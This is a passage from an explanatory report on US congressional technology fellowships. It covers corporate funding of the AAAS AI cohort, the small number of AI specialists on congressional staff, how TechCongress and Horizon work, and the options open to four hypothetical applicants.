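AAAS's reply addresses one version of the objection. If Microsoft could pick a sympathetic fellow and send that person to a senator drafting an AI bill, the fellowship would be close to lobbying. AAAS's control over hiring prevents Microsoft from picking the fellow, and the ordinary placement process makes it difficult to send a fellow to a chosen office. Chen, for example, still had to interview with offices after AAAS selected her.

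The separation from industry is incomplete, however. Chen told Wood that her interviewers included corporate chief technology officers and chief information officers, as well as lawyers, former fellows and research scientists. Wood doesn't name their companies, so they may have had no connection with the donors. But AAAS would have a stronger defence if it published its interviewers' affiliations and barred donors' employees from interviewing candidates.

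Selection also has no bearing on Stretton's objection, which concerns the work fellows do after they are placed. Even if AAAS drew the fellows by lot, they would still advise senators on AI bills, and companies affected by those bills would still pay part of the cost. Even if the companies ask for nothing, a fellow may hope to work for one of them later, and AAAS has a reason to keep donors content if it wants the cohort to continue.

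The donors also influenced which kind of expertise Congress received. An adviser to OpenAI proposed the cohort, and AI companies helped fund it. Congress might have wanted AI specialists most anyway, but the same donors would presumably have been reluctant to fund a fellowship on, say, antitrust enforcement against technology companies.

The ethics rules don't settle the matter. Companies that give 35 per cent are not the fellows' main funders, but the Senate's current guidance also bars fellows from working on issues related to the interests of any outside funder. If "funder" included AAAS's donors, the AI fellows could hardly have worked on AI. If it meant only AAAS, a company could avoid the rule by giving through an intermediary. A Senate disclosure form that named AAAS as the source of a fellow's pay would not reveal the companies.

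There is little sign that the money changed any legislation. POGO identified provisions in the 2016 energy bill that the sponsor wanted, but nobody seems to have done the same for the 2023 cohort. The Consumers LEARN AI Act imposes no evident duties on AI companies, which a critic might say suits them, but a public campaign about AI's limitations doesn't obviously benefit them. Wagstaff's list of AI measures from the 2023–24 Congress consists largely of research, pilot projects and prizes, with no regulation, but six fellows could not plausibly have caused that pattern.

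The objection is therefore strongest as a case for changing the funding. AAAS could pay for the cohort with money from foundations and individuals with no stake in AI companies, though it would have to replace about a third of the budget. This would remove the donors with the most direct commercial interest, but it would not end the argument, as the dispute over Open Philanthropy showed.

### AI work by the societies' own fellows

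An applicant who dislikes this kind of funding could consider the professional societies' fellowships instead, but few of their fellows have publicly described their own work on AI.

The clearest case is the APS fellow Ryan Nesselrodt, who spent a year in Representative John Garamendi's office. AI was one part of his job, and his work included an amendment on AI and nuclear weapons. APS News describes AI as one of several hard technical issues facing a Congress with few technically trained members.

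IEEE-USA seems the most likely source of AI specialists, but its public record is disappointing. IEEE Foundation's *IEEE-USA Government Fellows Program Builds Critical Connections Between Technologists and U.S. Policymakers* reports that over 170 IEEE members have served as government fellows since 1973. It quotes Marc Canellas, a 2017 fellow, who calls the year "the most formative 12 months in my life", but it mentions neither his host office nor any work on AI. Jenny Blessing, a 2025–26 fellow, does not seem to have published a detailed account yet. Another fellow, who worked from home during the pandemic, wrote for IEEE-USA InSight about cybersecurity policy and online influence campaigns, which are close to AI, but not about AI policy itself.

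Comparable accounts from AIP and American Mathematical Society fellows also seem to be missing. The mathematician Courtney Gibbons credits AAAS for her fellowship, though she is easily mistaken for a mathematical society fellow. The society had a different fellow that year. In *Math Meets Congress*, Gibbons describes a year on the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, working on federal grants, data policy and AI. Axios (2023) included her in a list of Democratic AI staffers to watch that June. Her case shows that a AAAS fellow could reach the centre of AI legislation before the special cohort existed.

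Society fellows may work on AI more often than the record shows. Aides in personal offices cover whatever comes up, which now often includes AI, and a society for physicists may prefer to publicise its fellows' work on physics. Still, an applicant can't tell from the record how likely a society fellowship is to lead to AI work, or to an AI policy job afterwards.

### How few AI specialists Congress employs

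Defenders of outside funding point to a real shortage of AI staff in Congress. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*, found in October that no House member appeared to employ anyone in their personal office to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to recruit the first, for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Moran calls the post a fellowship, but Irwin describes it as a job on his personal staff, so it may not be funded by an outside sponsor, as fellowships usually are.

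Other offices give AI to an aide who also handles several subjects. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, hears from aides whose boss "wants to do something on AI" but has given them no further direction, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. A member can still be active on AI without a specialist. Moran had already introduced a bill requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and co-sponsored another on shutting down AI models. But personal staff often depend on committee staff for technical knowledge, and Moran sits on none of the committees most relevant to major AI bills.

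Technology companies have far more lobbyists than AAAS has congressional fellows. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, notes that six of the largest companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 350 in total. Wagstaff counted 36 AAAS congressional fellows in all subjects, for about 90 openings. Turning away fellows because of who funds them would probably leave many offices relying more on company lobbyists. This is the best argument for accepting imperfect funding, although it holds only if the fellows are more independent than the lobbyists they replace.

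### One-year fellows and permanent staff

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thinks privately funded technology fellowships do some good, especially when fellows stay in government. But he asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". The scientists who started the 1973 programme had expected Congress to do roughly that within a few years.

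In Congress, by contrast, staffing has fallen. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, shows that House committees had 2,233 staff in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023. Much of the fall came in a single year, from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995, after Newt Gingrich became Speaker on a promise to cut committee staff by a third. Noveck (2025) testified to a House subcommittee that committee staff was about 40 per cent below its 1980 level, and that expertise in the agencies that support Congress had fallen by 45 per cent since the mid-1970s.

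Some work takes longer than a fellowship. Lenhart, a former congressional aide, describes a 16-month House investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook in which committee staff gathered nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people. A fellow who arrived at the start could have helped but would have left before the end. On a smaller scale, Wagstaff's fellowship was long enough to get her bill introduced, but others had to carry it through the next Congress.

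A fellow who stays on avoids this problem, but most do not. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the program's 130 fellows had become full-time congressional staff. Permanent staff can lose their jobs too. The majority party hires most committee staff, and Democrats are due to take over the House in January, so some of its few AI experts will probably have to leave. Fellows also arrive with recent technical knowledge, which is an advantage in a field that changes as quickly as AI, but they are more useful alongside experienced staff than in place of them.

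Congress once had another source of such knowledge, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to study technical questions for its committees. A board of legislators balanced between the parties oversaw the office. According to Transformer, the OTA had produced about 750 reports and cost $22 million a year by the time Congress closed it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 to take over part of this work. That team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, but Kosar does not consider it a full substitute.

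In late October 2026 Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to revive the OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. One Republican, Jay Obernolte, and three Democrats co-sponsored it. The new office would have to answer questions from Congress within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Similar bills have failed before, and this one will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January. The bill does not specify a budget. The most recent request for such an office was $6 million, but Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent of the old OTA would now cost closer to $100 million. The bill would not end the reliance on temporary experts, because some of the office's staff could be scientists and engineers on leave from universities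 or industry for up to a year at a time.

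## How TechCongress differs, and who can apply where

Travis Moore founded TechCongress in late 2015 because he had needed it himself. As legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman, he had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) recounts that nobody in Congress could answer Moore's technical questions, so he went to a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". He modelled TechCongress on a fellowship for health professionals, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), so it resembles the society programmes in most respects. The main differences are who can apply, who pays and how much help fellows get in finding an office.

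### Two tracks and a January start

TechCongress takes one class a year, in January. The early-career track, called the Congressional Innovation Fellowship, is for people with two to six years of experience since their first degree, and the senior track is for people with eight or more. Applicants with seven years select both, and TechCongress decides the track and stipend case by case. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* counts graduate study and full-time military service as experience but not internships, so an engineer with a five-year PhD and three years in industry qualifies for the senior track. Graduates with only a bachelor's degree and no work experience can't apply.

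Neither track requires a doctorate, a master's degree or membership of a society. TechCongress accepts graduates of coding bootcamps, and people who have left technical work for law or public policy. Of the 16 biographies in TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, five mention only a bachelor's degree, two of them in political science, and none mentions a completed PhD. By contrast, five of the six fellows in the first AAAS AI cohort had a PhD. TechCongress is less open on nationality, and accepts only US citizens and people eligible for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme for some immigrants who arrived as children.

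TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists an early-career stipend of $78,000 a year, or $6,500 a month, but the 2027 term runs only from January to October, so fellows receive $65,000 before an optional two-week extension. According to a job advertisement, America's Future's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellow* (2026), senior fellows receive $100,600 for twelve months and can extend for a month to look for work. TechCongress' own page, *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, still lists the 2026 stipend of $96,750. The new senior rate is higher than those of IEEE-USA, APS and AIP, while the early-career rate is lower than all three.

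Fellows on both tracks also get up to $425 a month towards health insurance, which they can buy through the same exchange as members of Congress and their staff. TechCongress adds up to $2,000 each for relocation, the first month's housing and travel, and $500 for work clothes.

In odd-numbered years, a January start has one advantage over a September start: fellows arrive with a new Congress, when offices are still hiring and few bills exist yet. The next class TechCongress recruits will start in January of 2028, an election year, so its early-career fellows will leave just before the election. Senior fellows will stay for the weeks after it, when Congress often rushes to finish bills before they lapse.

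### Applying without recommendation letters

A TechCongress application consists of separate essays on qualifications and motivation, a technology policy memo, a résumé of up to two pages and the names of two referees. TechCongress doesn't ask the referees for letters, and it tells applicants before contacting their referees. This probably helps people whose employers don't know they are thinking of leaving. AIP asks for three letters at the start.

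Applicants must remove their names, photographs and LinkedIn addresses from the résumé, because the first review is anonymous. They can list publications if they black out their own names. TechCongress does not forbid using AI to write the application, but it points out that every applicant has access to the same language models. Candidates who pass the first review have a 20-minute interview and then a 45-minute one. The process takes eight to ten weeks. Applications for January 2027 closed on 25 June 2026, and the round for January 2028 will open in summer 2027.

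An applicant who cares only about AI may want to hide that. Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that it was "a red flag" when people said they wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. TechCongress' *About Us* likewise says the program avoids candidates with narrow interests or agendas. But it hopes to fill one or two places in the 2027 class with people from climate and energy, government innovation, or science and research. AI isn't on that list, presumably because enough ordinary applicants already have AI expertise. The safest approach is to present AI as one's strongest subject and show in the memo or essays that one could also handle privacy or telecommunications.

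### Three weeks of training and help with placement

TechCongress fellows spend three weeks in orientation, about a week longer than society fellows spend with AAAS. They study procedure, committee jurisdictions, hearings and memo-writing, and visit universities, civil society groups and technology companies. For the 2026 class, TechCongress also brought in former fellows to explain their work on particular bills, such as one on national data privacy (TechCongress, 2026).

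Fellows then look for an office, as society fellows do, but with more help. In January 2026 TechCongress held an event on Capitol Hill where fellows met staff from potential host offices. It also arranges interviews with interested offices and uses its contacts to reach others. The guide allows three weeks for this, although the 2026 class was due to interview throughout February and March. TechCongress says that every fellow has found a placement.

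Fellows may still end up in an office they did not expect. Victoria Houed, who applied in 2019, had hoped to work on consumer protection but went to the office of the Speaker of the House, which Houed told Roll Call was "not part of my plan at all".

Former fellows are useful contacts as well. TechCongress had placed 140 people by February 2026, far fewer than AAAS, but nearly all of them work or have worked on technology policy. They share job openings in a Slack group, and current fellows get up to three sessions with a career coach. A society fellow has the larger AAAS network, but most people in it work in fields other than technology policy.

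### From Silicon Valley money to foundations

TechCongress began with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Moore told Bordelon that by 2023 it had spent two years as an independent nonprofit that took no corporate money. It now also limits each funder to a quarter of its budget. The Knight and Ford foundations have supported it, and the Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* grant record lists $450,000 in 2023 and another $450,000 in 2026.

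This policy avoids corporate funding, the main complaint about the AAAS AI cohort. TechCongress also takes no positions on policy, whereas IEEE-USA and the American Nuclear Society both press Congress for things their members want. A TechCongress fellow who drafts a bill on AI standards has no sponsor that sells standards. But the foundations may have views on technology policy, and a single foundation could pay for nearly a quarter of the programme. People who objected to Open Philanthropy's fellows for that reason could object here too, though less strongly.

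Fellows must sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, covering past, present and future activities, paid or unpaid, and the financial interests of a partner or dependants. TechCongress says its standards are much higher than those of other congressional fellowships. That is hard to check from outside, but the program's funding limits are stricter than those of the AAAS AI cohort.

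### The AI Security Fellowship has closed

TechCongress has run one programme specifically for AI, the *AI Security Fellowship*, which sent technologists to federal agencies rather than Congress. Fellows needed at least seven years of experience or postgraduate study, and their year began in August or September 2024. They were to help carry out the 2023 executive order on AI, for example by preparing threat assessments and advising agency leaders on testing models. Possible hosts included the departments of Commerce, Energy, State and Homeland Security.

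TechCongress first announced this program as the AI Safety Fellowship, with a stipend of $190,000, nearly twice what its senior congressional fellows earn. The announcement doesn't name a funder, although TechCongress' ban on corporate money presumably applies. TechCongress described the fellowship as a one-time demonstration that agencies needed to hire such people. Applications are closed, and TechCongress says "we will not run this program again".

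### More than half of the 2026 fellows work on AI

The ordinary fellowship leads to AI work more often than its broad recruitment suggests. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes the portfolios of 15 fellows in 2026, and nine of those portfolios include AI. A tenth fellow works on export controls and semiconductors, which matter a great deal to AI policy. None of the three societies has published anything comparable.

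The nine fellows do different work. Elizabeth Merrigan works on AI governance and online safety for Senator Brian Schatz. Jeremy Yu works on AI and energy, including data centres and power transmission, for Representative Julie Fedorchak. Evan Straka works on AI and the future of work for Senator Mark Warner, and helps the office's staff use AI in their own research. Six of the nine are in personal offices, where they will probably spend part of their time on other subjects, as Ryan Nesselrodt did on the APS fellowship.

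An office that is busy with AI may still assign its fellow to other issues. Representative Lori Trahan co-wrote a nearly 270-page draft framework for governing frontier models, according to Transformer, but her TechCongress fellow covers consumer protection and privacy. These portfolio descriptions date from the start of the placements, so they may miss AI work that came up later.

### Staying in Congress is harder than getting in

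TechCongress says in its applicant guide that about a third of fellows stay in government, a third join civil society groups or think tanks, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy. Elsewhere on its site, it says over two-thirds stay in the "public sector". These claims are consistent only if the public sector includes think tanks and nonprofits, which is not what most people mean by the term.

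Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could, and blamed tight staff budgets. By the end of 2025, 27 per cent had stayed. Five of the 14 fellows in the 2025 class took permanent jobs in Congress (TechCongress, 2025), so the rate may be rising, though one small class is weak evidence of a trend. TechCongress lists AI in the new portfolios of two of those five, one in Senator Cynthia Lummis's office and the other at the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

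The programme has also grown more slowly than its backers hoped. When the Knight Foundation gave TechCongress $2.5 million, before the 2023 class, the programme had placed 65 fellows. It hoped to place 120 more and see about 40 of them become permanent staff. By February 2026 it had placed about 75 more. It sought up to 20 fellows for 2026, and 16 joined.

None of these figures measures how much the fellowship changed anyone's career, because people who apply already want to work in policy. Joel Burke worked at an AI start-up before his 2022 fellowship with Representative August Pfluger. He later worked for Senator Mike Rounds on AI legislation, and now handles AI and privacy policy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. A fellow with less relevant experience might have found it harder to stay in policy.

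### Horizon as the more AI-focused alternative

The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks for up to two years, and matches them with a host before they start full-time. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists salaries of $130,000 for fellows with a PhD or about three years of experience, and $190,000 or more for senior fellows with about twelve years. Junior fellows earn $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. Applications for 2027 closed on 30 August 2026. The 2023 dispute was about Open Philanthropy's funding of Horizon's congressional AI fellows.

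### Four applicants and their options

Suppose four people start looking for a fellowship in December 2026. All but the physicist are US citizens, and each is willing to join a society if necessary. The dates in the table are estimated from the programmes' usual calendars.

| | TechCongress | IEEE-USA | APS | AIP | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next chance to apply | Summer 2027 | By early January 2027 | By early November 2027 | By 1 December 2027 | By late August 2027 |
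| Start | January 2028 | September 2027 | September 2028 | September 2028 | Summer 2028 |
| Software engineer, bachelor's degree, five years' work | Yes, early-career | Only with a waiver | No | No | Yes |
| New PhD in machine learning | Yes, usually early-career | Yes | Only if the degree is close to physics | Only if the degree is close to the physical sciences | Yes |
| Physicist with a PhD and a green card | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
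| Senior engineer on leave from an AI company | Yes, after resolving the conflict | With a suitable degree and no outside pay | Only with a physics degree | Only with a PhD close to the physical sciences | Yes |

The software engineer should apply to TechCongress and Horizon in summer 2027, and not count on a waiver from IEEE-USA. By January 2028 they will have about six years of experience, the top of the early-career range, and waiting another year could move them into the intermediate tier. Their most likely conflict of interest is stock in their employer. If the company has an interest in technology bills, they should sell the stock before signing TechCongress's statement. They should also disclose any promise of their old job back, because the statement covers future activities.

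The new PhD can apply soonest. IEEE-USA requires the degree only before the fellowship begins, so a student who will finish in summer 2027 can apply this January. If IEEE-USA rejects them, they can try TechCongress a few months later. IEEE-USA also pays more, at $95,000 for a year against $65,000 for ten months. Many machine-learning graduates have a job offer from an AI company, and some companies might hold it open for a year. Accepting the offer would make it hard to advise an office on AI bills without a conflict, so the graduate should decline it or ask the ethics committee first. An IEEE-USA fellow must also avoid working on provisions that would benefit IEEE's standards business.

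The physicist has just missed AIP's 1 December deadline and will have to wait a year for the next round. Optica, which also accepts non-citizens, closed its round on 4 December. A geophysicist could still apply to the Geological Society of America by 24 January 2027. Horizon has accepted green card holders, and according to its 2026 notice at Rutgers University, fellows need only be eligible to work in the country. If AIP lets the physicist keep a university salary while on leave, they should avoid any bill that would fund their university or laboratory. After becoming a citizen, the physicist could also apply to TechCongress, APS and IEEE-USA.

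The engineer on leave has the most serious conflict, because their employer has the most at stake in the subject they know best. If they have a physics PhD, they could ask AIP to let them keep their company salary, but then both chambers' conflict rules would probably keep them from working on AI. IEEE-USA forbids outside income, so the engineer would have to take unpaid leave at least, and the right to return would still tie them to the company.

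The cleanest solution would be for the engineer to resign and sell any shares before applying to TechCongress' senior track. Recent work in the industry doesn't seem to disqualify applicants. Yalini Prabhakaran led responsible AI work at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, shortly before becoming a fellow, and now works on AI and antitrust for the Democratic staff of the House Judiciary Committee. A critic could still object that the engineer might return to the company afterwards, and about a third of fellows return to industry.
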